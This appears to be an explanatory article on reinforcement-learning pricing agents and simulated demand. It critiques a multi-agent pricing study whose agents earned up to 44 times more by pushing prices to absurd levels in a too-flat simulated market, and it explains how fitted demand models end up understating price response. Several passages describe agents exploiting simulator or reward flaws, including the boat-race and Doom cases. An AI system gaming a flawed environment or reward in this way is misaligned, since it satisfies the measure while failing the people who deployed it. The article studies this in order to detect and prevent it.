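# How learned pricing agents exploit simulated markets, and how to make the simulated demand more realistic

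## Pricing agents, simulated markets and price elasticity

Dynamic pricing is the practice of changing prices often in response to demand, stock and competitors' prices. It drew wide attention after the airline industry's deregulation in the 1970s, and ride-hailing companies and online retailers now use it too. A large online retailer sells too many products to price by hand, so software sets the prices. Much of that software follows fixed rules, such as adding a set margin to cost or slightly undercutting the cheapest rival. Since about 2000, researchers have also tried agents that learn their own rule by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to obtain more of a numerical reward. This learned rule, which maps what the agent observes to the price it sets, is called its policy.

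The agent runs most of its trials in a simulated market, where a demand model calculates the quantity sold from prices and other conditions. If the model is wrong about how shoppers react to price, the agent learns to set prices that suit the simulated shoppers rather than real ones.

### One training step

Neelakanta Pillai Santha Kumari Amma (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing*, built a fairly typical simulator, with three competing sellers and a demand model fitted to an online retailer's transactions. Several agents learn there at once and affect one another's rewards, which makes it a case of multi-agent reinforcement learning. One step stands for a month:

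1. Each agent observes its own situation: its current price, how fast its goods have been selling, how much stock is left.
2. Each agent sets a price, at most 30% above or below a reference price.
3. The simulator computes market demand, adds random noise, and divides the sales among the three sellers according to their prices.
4. Each agent receives its reward, which is the month's profit.
5. The simulator updates the sales history, stock and prices, and the next month begins.

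The learning algorithm uses records of what the agent observed, the price it set, the reward it received, and what it observed next. Over many such records, it shifts the policy towards prices that brought more reward. Later profit also counts, but this study discounts it by a factor of 0.99 per month, so a pound earned a year from now counts for about 89p. An agent can therefore learn to give up profit today if doing so earns enough extra profit later in the simulation.

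The agent never sees the demand curve. It sees only the profit at the price it chose, a condition known as bandit feedback (*Agentic Markets*, 2025), so it has to try different prices. The feedback can be even more limited. In *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026), agents that price web articles learn only whether a simulated buyer accepted the price, over 64,890 training queries.

### Why the training happens in a simulator

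Learning to set prices by trial and error takes many trials. A single training run in the three-seller study lasts 400 episodes of 24 months, or 800 simulated years, and the study made ten runs per algorithm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses the term "simulator omnipotence" for a researcher's ability to generate millions of such histories with almost no effort, which economists who work from market records cannot do.

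In *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reported one of the early field experiments with pricing agents, run on thousands of items at Alibaba's shopping site Tmall from July 2018. They warned that even a slightly wrong price online can quickly cause a large loss, and that an untrained agent performs very poorly at first. They therefore kept each price between the product's lowest and highest prices over a past period. They noted that robotics and games may have accurate simulators but pricing had none, so they first trained their agents on records of human specialists' decisions. The common approach now is to fit a demand model to such records and use it as a simulator. This lets agents practise without losing real money, but it adds no information about how shoppers respond to prices that nobody ever charged.

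Live trials can also damage shoppers' goodwill. The American grocery-delivery platform Instacart let retailers run random price tests to gauge shoppers' reactions. A study by Consumer Reports and two other non-profit groups found that some shoppers saw prices up to 23% higher than others did for the same groceries from the same store at the same time, according to CTV News. Fortune (2025) reported that nearly three in four items in the study had more than one price. Instacart ended all item price tests on its platform on 22 December 2025, admitting that they had left some people "questioning the prices they see".

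There are good reasons to simulate, but a perfect simulator of a real-world problem is prohibitively expensive to build, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes. An agent trained in an imperfect simulator also learns the simulator's flaws. For a pricing agent, the first number to check is the price elasticity of demand.

### Elasticity and the best price

The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage change in quantity sold for a one per cent rise in price:

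ε = (ΔQ/Q) / (ΔP/P)

Price elasticity (ε) is normally negative, since people buy less of what costs more. Some authors drop the minus sign. *Demand Elasticities in Antitrust Analysis* (Werden, 1998) does this, so an elasticity of 2 in that paper is −2 here. Demand is elastic when ε is below −1, and a price rise then loses so many sales that revenue falls. Demand is inelastic when ε is between −1 and 0, and a price rise then increases revenue. At exactly −1, revenue stays the same.

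From the elasticity follows the price that a profit-seeking agent will look for. Take a product with unit cost c, and suppose that sales follow Q = A·p^ε, where A is a constant for the size of the market. On this curve the elasticity is the same at every price. Profit is

π(p) = (p − c)·A·p^ε

and its slope, with |ε| for the elasticity without its sign, is

dπ/dp = A·p^(ε−1)·[ |ε|·c − (|ε| − 1)·p ]

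Everything in front of the square bracket is positive, so the bracket alone decides whether a higher price means more profit. If |ε| is greater than 1, the bracket is positive at low prices, negative at high ones, and zero at a single price in between:

p* = c·|ε| / (|ε| − 1)

Werden gives the same condition as (p − c)/p = 1/|ε|, which means that the seller's margin, as a share of the price, is one divided by the elasticity. With a unit cost of £5:

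| Elasticity ε | Best price p* | Margin as share of price |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | £7.50 | 33% |
| −2 | £10 | 50% |
| −1.5 | £15 | 67% |
| −1.2 | £30 | 83% |
| −1.05 | £105 | 95% |
| −1 or weaker | none | – |

The lower rows are somewhat suspect. A 10% price rise cuts sales by 10.8% at an elasticity of −1.2 and by 9.5% at −1.05. These two elasticities are hard to tell apart in noisy sales data, yet the best price is £30 at −1.2 and £105 at −1.05.

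The formula fails in the last row. When |ε| is 1 or less, the bracket is positive at every price, so raising the price always increases profit. At ε = −1, revenue is the same at every price while costs fall as fewer units sell, so profit rises toward a limit it never reaches. When |ε| is below 1, profit grows without bound. In both cases there is no finite best price, so an agent that learns well will raise its price to the ceiling the programmer has set, and its profit will depend on that ceiling. With the limits of the three-seller simulator, the ceiling would be 30% above the reference price.

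Hazenberg, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in Supply Chains*, measured a price elasticity of ε = −0.072 in the demand model behind their simulator. If that elasticity holds over the whole range, doubling the price multiplies sales by 2^−0.072, or 0.951, so the seller loses about 5% of its sales but takes about 90% more revenue. Profit rises even faster because the seller has fewer units to pay for. With a unit cost of £5, raising the price from £10 to £20 almost triples profit.

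Real demand does not stay inelastic at every price, if only because shoppers run out of money. Werden notes that demand normally becomes more elastic as the price rises, and a straight-line demand curve shows how. Suppose a shop sells 100 − 5p units at price p, so that nobody buys at £20. At £6 it sells 70 units and the elasticity is −0.43, which is inelastic. At £12.50 it sells 37.5 units and the elasticity is −1.67. If each unit costs £5, £12.50 is also the most profitable price. Generally, while demand is inelastic, a higher price increases revenue and lowers costs, so a seller who is free to choose keeps raising the price until demand turns elastic. Demand can be inelastic at today's price, but the optimum disappears if demand is inelastic at every price an agent might try.

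### One seller or the whole market

An elasticity also needs to specify whether it describes a market or a single firm. Market-level elasticity measures how total sales respond when all sellers raise their prices. Firm-level elasticity measures how one seller's sales respond when only that seller raises its prices, and it is usually much larger in magnitude because customers can switch to competitors.

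Suppose three sellers offer the same kind of mug at £10. Each buys the mugs for £5 and sells 100 a week, making a weekly profit of £500.

- All three go up to £11. A few shoppers decide that they can live without a mug, and total sales fall from 300 to 285. That is 5% fewer sales for a 10% higher price, a market-level elasticity of −0.5. Each seller now sells 95 mugs and makes £570.
- Only the first seller goes up to £11. It loses 30 customers, of whom 25 buy from the other two and 5 buy nothing. Its firm-level elasticity is −3. It sells 70 mugs and makes £420.

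The same shoppers can make a higher price profitable for the three sellers together but not for any one of them alone. When each seller sets its own price and takes the others' as given, the formula for p* should use the firm-level elasticity, as Werden explains. With a constant firm-level elasticity of −3, the formula gives £7.50, which is below what the three charge now. Competition can hold prices down even where total demand barely changes with price.

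In a simulator, the two elasticities often come from different pieces of code. Neelakanta Pillai Santha Kumari Amma's simulator, for instance, has one component for total demand and another that divides it among sellers, with a parameter for how strongly price differences move customers between them. Either component can be wrong while the other is right. If a programmer gives each seller its own copy of the market-level curve and leaves out switching between sellers, all three agents face an elasticity of −0.5 instead of −3, and nothing stops them from raising their prices to the ceiling.

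### Real features and simulator loopholes

A human pricing manager who saw the price of a mug rise from £10 to £100 with hardly a lost sale would suspect an error in the spreadsheet. A pricing agent can't recognise such an error, because it has nothing to compare the simulator with. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of learning systems that found solutions their designers had not expected, and concludes that an agent is "bound only by what is actually implemented". One case comes close to pricing, because its simulator was also a model fitted to data. An agent practised the video game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of the game, and found a way of moving that kept the monsters from ever firing. This relied on an error in the imitation and did not work in the real game.

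Dharna and colleagues distinguish between two problems. The first is a reward that poorly represents what the designer wanted, as when an agent collects points in a boat race and never finishes. The second is an environment with a flaw that the agent can exploit, even though the reward is fine. Flat simulated demand is an example of the second, since profit may be exactly what the firm wants, but the simulated shoppers don't respond realistically to price.

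In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) call this "simulator exploitation" and give a way to measure it. Let V(M) be what a policy earns in the real environment M, and V(M̂) what it earns in the simulator M̂. The difference |V(M) − V(M̂)| measures how misleading the simulator is about that policy, and the most worrying policy is the one with the largest difference. The difference can be large even when the simulator is accurate on average, because an error that hardly matters for past behaviour can occur in exactly the situations a trained agent ends up in.

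Suppose the straight-line shop's past prices all lay within 10% of £6, and an analyst fitted a curve with a constant elasticity of −0.43 to its sales. Over that range the curve is accurate to within half a unit, so it would pass any test against past sales. If an agent trains on this curve with a price ceiling of £18, the most profitable price in the simulator is £18, with sales of about 44 units and a profit of £568. At that price the real shop would sell 10 units and make £130, less than half of the £281 it could make at £12.50.

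A simulator loophole is a strategy of this sort, which is profitable in the simulator only because of an assumption that does not hold in the real market. Hazenberg and colleagues warn of "loophole-driven strategies" in the same sense. Other strategies exploit a real feature of the market and would stay profitable outside the simulator. One example is charging more in December, if real shoppers do buy more then. Another is a tacit understanding among the three mug sellers to stay at £11. This may be unwelcome and perhaps unlawful, but it is not a loophole, because the sellers could earn the extra £70 each in the real market too.

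The agent's behaviour alone cannot show which of the two it is, so evidence about the shoppers is also needed. When prices climb to the ceiling while sales hold steady, the logs look the same whether the seller runs the only pharmacy on an island or a mug shop with many online competitors.

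## A case in full: agents trained on demand that barely reacts to price

Hazenberg and colleagues simulated four competing sellers using their demand model, which has an elasticity of −0.072. Sellers that learned earned up to 44 times as much revenue as sellers that followed fixed rules. Hazenberg and colleagues suspected that the learning sellers had exploited the inelastic demand. They are probably right, but their published figures do not prove it, and some are inconsistent with one another.

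Three researchers at the University of Amsterdam and one at the accounting firm KPMG wanted to know whether learning agents could set prices inside the software companies use to manage purchasing, stock and accounts. Prices in that software usually follow fixed formulas.

### The sales records

*Online Retail II* (Chen, 2012) contains 1,067,371 rows of transactions from a British online gift seller, covering 1 December 2009 to 9 December 2011. Many of the company's customers are wholesalers, so the "shopper" in this market is often a shopkeeper who orders by the box.

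Hazenberg and colleagues kept only the rows with a customer number, 77.2% of the total, and treated them as business purchases. The customers they left out paid 55.7% more on average, and 142.3% more for mugs, so the demand model learned mostly from buyers who paid less.

Some of the price differences in the records come from order size. Unit prices were 58.5% lower for orders of 10 to 50 items than for orders of 1 to 10, so a low price often reflects a large order rather than a price cut. The records also contain only purchases, so a price that nobody would pay never appears in them. *Causal Multi-Task Demand Learning*, a 2026 paper that uses the same retailer's data, notes that days without sales leave no row.

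Finally, all the records come from one seller. They contain no case of a customer comparing two shops and choosing the cheaper one, so the four-seller market had to be built from a single seller's history.

### The demand model

The paper adds up sales by week, giving 8,777 observations, each covering one product in one week. It then fits a LightGBM model, which consists of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. The model forecasts a week's sales from 21 inputs, including the price, the time of year and sales in earlier weeks.

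On test data the model had an R² of 0.74, meaning it accounted for 74% of the variation in sales. In cross-validation, which repeats the fitting and testing on different parts of the data, the average R² was only 0.59. The paper attributes the difference to more predictable patterns in the test set. The average error was 63 units a week. Recent sales and their trend were among the most important inputs. Because a product that sold well last week usually sells well this week, a model can get a good R² from these inputs while capturing very little of the effect of price.

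The paper measures the elasticity by multiplying the prices in the test data by factors from 0.5 to 2.5, leaving the other inputs alone and recording the forecasts. It does not state which part of the resulting curve the −0.072 describes. Even if the figure covers the whole range, which is the reading that makes customers most responsive, a seller that raised its price fivefold would lose only 29% of its sales.

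The published elasticity of −0.072 is measured with the other inputs held fixed, including last week's sales. In a running simulator, however, a price rise lowers this week's sales, which then become an input to next week's forecast. Suppose that a 1% drop in past sales lowers the next forecast by 0.8%. The elasticity for a lasting price rise then builds up over the weeks to −0.072 / (1 − 0.8), or −0.36. Demand would still be inelastic, but five times as responsive to price as the published number suggests. The agents face the elasticity in the running simulator, which the paper does not report.

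### Four sellers and two simulated years

Each of the four agents sells the same five products, with the same costs and starting prices. A step represents one week, and an episode lasts 104 weeks. Each combination of sellers has eight runs of 30 episodes. Every week an agent sees, among other things, how its prices compare with its competitors', its sales trend, its market share and whether it is the holiday season. It then adjusts its prices, and the demand model forecasts its sales.

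The agent's reward is the change in its revenue since the previous week, minus a penalty that grows with the square of the price change. A 10% price change therefore incurs four times the penalty of a 5% change. Costs are not part of the reward and matter only through a price floor, which is specified for one of the algorithms as 1.05 times cost.

The paper describes no ceiling on prices. An agent that raised a price by the full 10% every week would end the episode charging about 18,000 times the starting price, so a £5 mug would cost over £90,000. If the elasticity stayed at −0.072 at every price, the simulated customers would still buy about half as many mugs as before.

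The study compares three learning algorithms:

- MADQN (Multi-Agent Deep Q-Network) gives each agent a neural network that estimates the future reward from each of a few price steps between −10% and +10%. The agent usually takes the step with the highest estimate. Each agent learns separately, from its own reward.
- QMIX gives each agent a similar network and adds another that combines the agents' estimates into one value for the whole group. The agents learn from a shared reward, which can favour high prices by itself.
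- MADDPG (Multi-Agent Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient) lets an agent choose a price change of any size within its limits. One network, the actor, chooses the change. Another, the critic, sees what all four agents observe and do, and estimates how good the result will be. The actor shifts towards choices that the critic rates higher. The critic works only during training, so each agent later sets its prices alone.

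A MADQN or QMIX agent explores by sometimes taking a random step instead of using its estimates. The probability of a random step, called the exploration rate, starts at 100% and falls during training. MADDPG explores by adding random noise to the actor's choice.

The rule-based sellers do not learn. Their five rules are a fixed markup on cost, a price slightly below the competitors' average, a price anchored to past sales data, a price that follows recent demand up and down, and a price that follows the season. None of these rules involves searching for the price that earns the most.

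### The results

Revenue is the average per seller over all 30 episodes and all eight runs. The measure of fairness is Jain's index, which for four sellers ranges from 0.25, when one seller takes all the revenue, to 1, when all four earn the same. Price volatility is how much prices move from week to week.

| Sellers in the market | Revenue per seller | Multiple of rule-based | Jain's index | Price volatility |
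|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rule-based | £22,817 | 1.0 | 0.990 | 0.024 |
| Four MADDPG | £89,861 | 3.9 | 0.882 | 0.052 |
| Four QMIX | £393,121 | 17.2 | 0.695 | 0.075 |
| Four MADQN | £997,669 | 43.7 | 0.584 | 0.085 |
| Two MADDPG, two MADQN | £709,224 | 31.1 | 0.529 | 0.069 |
| Two MADDPG, two QMIX | £213,682 | 9.4 | 0.642 | 0.068 |
| One MADQN, three rule-based | £945,045 | 41.4 | 0.999 | 0.083 |
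| One MADDPG, three rule-based | £75,734 | 3.3 | 0.990 | 0.050 |

A rule-based seller took about £44 a week for each of its products. A MADQN seller took about £1,919 for the same gifts.

For the three markets in which all four sellers used the same learning algorithm, the paper reports no significant difference from the rule-based market (p = 0.125). This result carries no information, because the test could not have produced a lower p-value. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares pairs of measurements, and there were only four pairs, one per seller. Four pairs can point up or down in 16 combinations, so even when all four point the same way, the two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125, however large the gain. The paper attributes the result to the small sample and suggests adding more agents, but it already had eight runs. Using one pair per run would have reduced the lowest possible p-value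 to 2/256, or about 0.008.

### How high prices must have gone

Revenue is price times quantity, so a seller can multiply its revenue by 44 only by charging far more or selling far more. Halving the price adds only 5% to the quantity sold, so the MADQN agents must have charged far more.

If sales do not react to price, these agents' prices were on average about 44 times those of the rule-based sellers. If sales react with a constant elasticity of −0.072, multiplying price by m multiplies revenue by m^(1 − 0.072). Solving m^0.928 = 43.7 gives m ≈ 59. The same calculation gives about 21 for QMIX and 4.4 for MADDPG. The implied prices would be higher if customers were more responsive, because the agents would have had to make up for the lost sales. At the long-run elasticity of −0.36 from the example above, a 44-fold revenue gain requires prices about 370 times as high.

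All of these prices except MADDPG's are far above 2.5 times the recorded price, the highest level at which the elasticity was measured. Models made of decision trees give flat demand beyond the prices in their data, so sales may well have stopped falling somewhere above that level. If sales fell at the measured rate up to 2.5 times the recorded price and then stayed flat, the answer is about 47.

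These are also averages over two years, and each episode begins at the ordinary starting price. Suppose sales are flat, the rule-based sellers stay near the starting price, and a MADQN agent raises its price by the same percentage every week. To average 44 times the starting price, the agent would have to raise its price by about 5.5% a week, and it would end the second year at about 240 times the starting price. No real gift shop could do this, so most of the 44-fold gain must be an artefact of the simulator.

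### The authors' explanation

Hazenberg and colleagues give much the same diagnosis in their discussion of limitations. They write that several agents, including MADQN and QMIX, exploited the inelastic demand by raising prices across episodes. They call this optimal within the simulation, but expect that customers in a more elastic market would prevent it. They suggest that future simulators use data from more elastic markets or model consumers who differ in their response to price.

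The paper's conclusion is less careful, presenting MADQN's revenue as confirmation of the advantage of "data-driven adaptation". But if any price rise increases revenue in the simulator, high revenue has little to do with adapting to data. With an elasticity of −0.072 and no smoothing of price changes, a simple rule that raises the price by 10% every week would earn about a thousand times the starting revenue, far more than any of the learning agents. The study included no such rule, and its rule-based sellers mostly kept their prices near ordinary levels.

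A simulator with more elastic demand also has to subtract costs from the reward, because these agents are rewarded for revenue rather than profit. The difference hardly matters while demand is inelastic. But if demand were elastic at every price, a lower price would always bring in more revenue, and the agents would cut prices to the floor.

### Learning or chance?

The arithmetic shows that prices rose, but the paper also claims that the agents learned to raise them. It contains no graph or table of prices over time, and its description of the training does not rule out that prices drifted upwards by chance.

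According to the paper, the exploration rate for MADQN and QMIX starts at 100% and is multiplied by 0.995 each episode. After 30 episodes it would still be 86% (0.995^30). About 93% of all price steps during training would be random, so the results would mostly reflect random pricing.

Random steps can push prices up if there is a floor and no ceiling. Suppose an agent changes its price by −10%, −5%, 0, +5% or +10% with equal probability. The steps average zero, so without a floor the expected price stays the same. A floor limits how far a run of cuts can lower the price but leaves runs of increases unlimited, so the average price gradually rises.

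But the effect is small. An agent that starts at the floor, where the effect is strongest, would on average end the two years at about 1.7 times its starting price. There are also too few deliberate choices to add much. Even if every one had been a 10% rise, the average price over the 30 episodes would be perhaps two or three times the starting price. If the exploration rate really fell this slowly, a 44-fold gain is hard to explain.

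One possibility is that, contrary to the paper, prices did not return to their starting level after each episode. The 30 episodes would then form one continuous run of 3,120 weeks, or 60 years. Over that time, random price changes and a price floor would lift the average price to about six times the starting level. An additional upward drift of less than 0.2% a week, from a tendency to choose rises over cuts, would be enough to bring the average to 44.

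Alternatively, the code may have lowered the exploration rate after every week, making the paper's "per episode" a slip. The rate would then reach its minimum of 5% during the sixth episode, after which the agents would mostly follow what they had learned. Only about 10% of all steps would be random, and the paper's explanation would hold.

This second possibility fits the other settings better. The exploration rate has a minimum of 5%, but if it were reduced once per episode, the agents would need almost 600 episodes to reach that minimum, and they trained for 30. MADDPG's noise starts at 0.2 and is multiplied by 0.9995 at each reduction, down to a minimum of 0.05. Reaching that minimum would take over 2,700 episodes with one reduction per episode, but with one per week it happens in the 27th of the 30 episodes, which looks like a planned schedule.

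MADQN earned two and a half times as much as QMIX, which also suggests that the agents were not acting almost entirely at random. The two algorithms have the same exploration schedule, so if nearly all of their steps had been random, they should have earned similar amounts, unless their price steps or limits differed.

So the agents probably did learn that higher prices earn more. A control market in which four sellers choose their price steps at random would have shown whether they did, and so would a graph of prices by week and episode.

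### Numbers that do not fit together

The market with one MADQN agent and three rule-based sellers is the hardest to explain. Its revenue per seller is 41 times that of the purely rule-based market, almost as much as with four MADQN agents. If the learning agent had earned all the extra money, Jain's index would be about 0.26. The reported index is 0.999, so all four sellers earned practically the same. A seller that prices just below its competitors' average might have raised its price when the MADQN agent did, but a seller that charges a fixed markup on cost doesn't respond to competitors' prices.

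The two figures may describe different episodes, because the revenue is an average over the whole training, whereas the fairness index may come only from its end. The reported gap between revenue and the highest revenue any agent achieved supports this. The gap is 96% for this market. Taken literally, a typical seller earned 4% of the maximum, so a few enormous results may have produced most of the average. In that case, the agent's large revenues did not come at the end of training, when it had learned the most, and that would weaken the paper's explanation. Either way, the 41-fold revenue is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that rule-based competitors limit the influence of learning agents.

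For the market with one MADDPG agent and three rule-based sellers, the text gives total revenue as £628,016, but the table's average of £75,734 for each of the four sellers makes £302,936. Four rule-based sellers together took £91,268, so revenue more than tripled on the lower figure and rose almost sevenfold on the higher one, although the paper describes the increase as modest.

Some of the metrics do not measure what their names suggest. In economics, a Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no seller can gain by changing only its own price. The study's "Nash equilibrium proximity" is

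1 − min(1, 10 × average weekly price change)

with the price change as a fraction, taken over recent weeks. A seller that never changes its price scores a perfect 1, however bad that price is. A seller that changes it by 10% a week scores 0. The authors take the score of 0.9999 for one MADDPG agent among three rule-based sellers as a sign that such mixed markets may move towards an equilibrium, but all it shows is that prices had stopped moving. If each seller faces inelastic demand and no ceiling, there is no equilibrium to move towards. The score is still useful for something else. MADQN's 0.5788 corresponds to price changes of about 4.2% a week, so its prices had not settled by the time the authors measured them.

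The reported values for "price convergence" do not fit its formula, which is one minus the ratio of the standard deviation of prices to the highest price. With four or more positive prices, this cannot be lower than about 0.42, yet the study reports 0.0131 for MADQN and 0.0402 for QMIX. The list of symbols under the formulas includes an average price that none of the formulas uses, so perhaps the code divided by the average instead of the highest price. A value of 0.0131 would then mean that the standard deviation was about as large as the average price, and that some prices were many times higher than others.

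Price volatility and "adjustment magnitude" have almost the same formula, the average percentage price change from week to week. For MADQN, volatility is 8.5% and adjustment magnitude is 3.6%. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with the revenue. If every price had risen by 3.6% every week, the average price over an episode would be only about ten times the starting price. With an average weekly change of 3.6%, the average price could reach 44 times the starting price only if prices rose much faster for a few products or runs than for the rest.

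The code could clear up most of this, including how the exploration rate fell and whether prices returned to their starting level. Hazenberg and colleagues posted the paper on 3 July 2025, and no code or later version has appeared since. The revenue figures are therefore best read as a sign of runaway prices in the simulator, not as a measure of how much better one algorithm is than another.

### The same shop with limits on prices

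Other researchers have trained pricing agents on this retailer's records without such extreme results. Neelakanta Pillai Santha Kumari Amma also used a demand model made of decision trees, fitted to the 50 best-selling products, but the simulator's 30% limits restrained prices. The best algorithm earned 16% more than MADDPG and 47% more than agents that learned separately.

Limits on prices make gains of that size much more likely than a 44-fold gain. Even if sales did not react to price at all, a seller that moved from the bottom of the range to the top would raise its revenue by only 86%, since 1.3 / 0.7 is 1.86. The researcher also tested differently, switching exploration off every 20 episodes to measure the learned policies' profit without random steps. Hazenberg and colleagues' averages include all the random steps of early training.

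*Graph-Attentive MAPPO for Dynamic Retail Pricing* (2025) uses the same two-year dataset as Hazenberg and colleagues, but only the 60 most active products from July to December 2011. Its agents set each product's price by choosing from a fixed set of multiples of its reference price, within limits meant to be plausible for a retailer.

Limits like these stop prices from rising indefinitely, but they do not make the simulated customers more realistic. If demand reacts too little to price, raising prices to the ceiling will add a believable 20% or 50% to profit instead of an absurd 4,000%. The three-seller study reports profit, fairness, price volatility and how often sellers undercut one another, but it does not list average prices among its measures. Without average prices, a reader cannot tell whether its agents found a good price or just the highest one allowed.

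## How fitted demand models come out too flat

A demand model can forecast sales well while the seller keeps pricing much as before, and still be wrong about what would happen at other prices. A pricing agent needs the model to be right about those other prices. *Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making* (Cristian, Harsha and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two fitted demand curves that have the same mean squared error but produce different revenue curves, so a seller who relies on one earns more than a seller who relies on the other. Several common errors make a model's response to price too flat while leaving its forecasts accurate, and one model can contain all of them.

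### Trees outside the price support

The price support is the range of prices in the data used to fit a demand model. Beyond either end of that range, the demand predicted by a decision tree stops changing with price.

Suppose a candle costs a shop £2, and the shop has tried selling it at £2, £3, £4, £5 and £6. Weekly sales are 120 − 15p, where p is the price in pounds, so nobody buys at £8 or more. A decision tree fitted to these records splits them at £2.50, £3.50, £4.50 and £5.50 and predicts the average sales in each group.

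| Price | Real sales | Tree's prediction | Real profit | Profit according to the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | 90 | 90 | £0 | £0 |
| £3 | 75 | 75 | £75 | £75 |
| £4 | 60 | 60 | £120 | £120 |
| £5 | 45 | 45 | £135 | £135 |
| £6 | 30 | 30 | £120 | £120 |
| £7 | 15 | 30 | £75 | £150 |
| £10 | 0 | 30 | £0 | £240 |
| £60 | 0 | 30 | £0 | £1,740 |

Prices of £60 and £600 are both above all four splits, so the tree puts them in the same group as £6 and predicts 30 candles sold at each. The tree predicts sales perfectly at every price the shop has charged, but an agent allowed to charge up to £60 would charge £60, and the real shop would sell nothing at that price.

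The same thing happens on a smaller scale within the range of observed prices. The tree predicts 45 sales at every price from £4.51 to £5.49, so the agent can raise its price to £5.49 without losing any simulated sales. At that price, the simulated profit is £157 and the real profit is £131. Using more trees doesn't remove the flat tail, because a random forest averages its trees and LightGBM adds them up, and an average or sum of flat lines is also flat.

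Farrell, Liang and Misra (2026), in *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity*, demonstrate the problem on real data. A South African lender had offered people short-term loans at randomly chosen interest rates, and the data cover 40,507 people and 46 different rates. The interest rate is the price of the loan, and demand is the share of people who applied. Farrell and colleagues fitted random forests, neural networks and a logit model, which is a standard formula for yes-or-no choices:

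P(apply) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁ + θ₂r)))

Here r is the interest rate, θ₁ sets the loan's general appeal, and θ₂, which is negative, sets how strongly a higher rate deters people. Within the range of the data, a smoothed forest, both neural networks and the logit model all gave plausible demand curves. Farrell and colleagues then extended three of the curves to an interest rate of 200%. The forest's demand was flat at high rates, so revenue grew without bound and the best interest rate was infinite. The neural network's curve closely matched the logit curve within the data but diverged from it outside. Only the logit model gave a reasonable best rate. Its elasticity is θ₂·r·(1 − P), which grows in magnitude as the rate rises, so demand must eventually become elastic.

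The forest failed even though the lender had randomised its rates. Randomisation makes the measured response trustworthy at the rates people were offered, but it gives no information about higher rates. The logit model's prediction at 200% isn't evidence about borrowers either. As Farrell and colleagues stress, extrapolation rests on assumptions, and the logit formula is only a more sensible assumption than flat demand.

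This error is easy to find by plotting predicted sales against price for one product at a time, well past the highest recorded price, and looking for a horizontal tail. The recorded price range should be that product's own. A model trained on a whole catalogue may have plenty of data at £25, but if all of it comes from lamps, it is little help in predicting how a mug that normally sells for £5 would sell at £25.

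Trees can work well if the seller keeps prices within the range covered by the training data. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) describes how the European fashion retailer Zalando sets prices during sales campaigns. Zalando's system also forecasts demand with LightGBM, but it only chooses discounts, so it never has to predict sales above the full price. In 23 live tests across 12 markets, it earned about 6% more profit than Zalando's earlier mix of algorithms and manual pricing, with similar sales and revenue.

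### Building economics into the curve

One common fix is a monotonicity constraint, which stops a model from predicting higher sales at a higher price. *Monodense Deep Neural Model for Determining Item Price Elasticity* (2026) builds one into a neural network, because models trained on retail transactions often produce positive elasticities. *Profit-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Product Improvement* (2026) imposes one on a model of manga sales in Japan before using the model to choose prices.

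The constraint rules out curves where demand rises with price but does little about flat ones. The candle tree already satisfies it because its demand curve is a horizontal line. A stricter version that requires a negative elasticity everywhere would still allow an elasticity of −0.01.

*Integrable Elasticity via Neural Demand Potentials* (Heredia and Roncel, 2026) adds more economic structure. Its network represents the logarithm of demand as a smooth function of the logarithms of all the prices in a product category. The surface is smooth, so it has no steps for an agent to exploit, and its slopes give the model's elasticities exactly. Training penalises positive own-price elasticities without ruling them out, and it discourages very large effects of one product's price on another's sales. On a supermarket chain's beer sales, the network predicted new data better than a standard regression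 in logarithms and gave more stable elasticities. Heredia and Roncel caution that these elasticities describe the fitted surface under the chain's existing pricing and are not identified causal effects. If the sales records make demand look flatter than it is, a smooth network fitted to them will be too flat as well.

Farrell and colleagues propose a hybrid that keeps the logit formula but uses a neural network to calculate θ₁ and θ₂ from each person's characteristics. The model can then represent some borrowers as much more sensitive to the interest rate than others, while the formula still determines how demand behaves at high rates. A builder who uses this method should check how θ₂ varies across customers, because simulated demand will again be nearly flat for any group whose θ₂ is close to zero.

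The logit model is a structural model, meaning it is derived from a theory of how people choose. Mao and Xu (2020), in *Ensemble Learning with Statistical and Structural Models*, tested how much such a theory helps when part of it is wrong. They simulated shoppers who divide their income between one good and everything else. A quadratic curve fitted demand well at the observed prices but predicted it badly outside that range. A structural model with one parameter deliberately set wrong fitted demand worse at the observed prices but predicted it much better outside them. A random forest combining the two models predicted demand well in both ranges.

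Mao and Xu judged the models by their predictions, and for a pricing agent their misspecified model would be a trap. In this kind of model the price elasticity is

ε = −σ − (1 − σ)·s

where s is the share of income spent on the good and σ measures how readily shoppers replace it with other things. The true σ was 2, which puts the elasticity between −2 and −1. The wrong parameter implies a σ of 2/3 and an elasticity between −0.67 and −1, so demand is inelastic at every price and there is no finite best price. A structural formula only stops runaway prices if it allows demand to become elastic. The builder should therefore calculate the elasticity it implies at the highest price an agent may charge.

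Cristian and colleagues' robust method uses all the models that fit the data about equally well, instead of a single curve. For each price, it takes the lowest reward that any of these models predicts, then picks the price where this lowest reward is highest. In the candle shop, the tree and the straight line fit past sales equally well, but the line predicts no sales at £60. With these two models, the method would choose £5, which is the right price.

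### Last week's sales

Most demand models take recent sales as an input, and those sales also carry information about price. If a shop raised a price in March and left it there, a model can forecast April's sales accurately while putting hardly any weight on the price, because the previous week's sales already reflect the increase.

The effect can be large. Suppose a 1% higher price immediately cuts sales by 1%, so the true elasticity is −1. Sales also depend on the product's popularity, which drifts over time, with a fifth of any deviation from its normal level disappearing each week. Prices drift independently of popularity and vary about as much, but only 5% of a price deviation disappears each week. An analyst then regresses this week's sales on this week's price and last week's sales, all in logarithms. With plenty of data, the estimated price coefficient is about −0.31 and the coefficient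 on last week's sales is about 0.73. The same bias could easily make a product with elastic demand appear inelastic.

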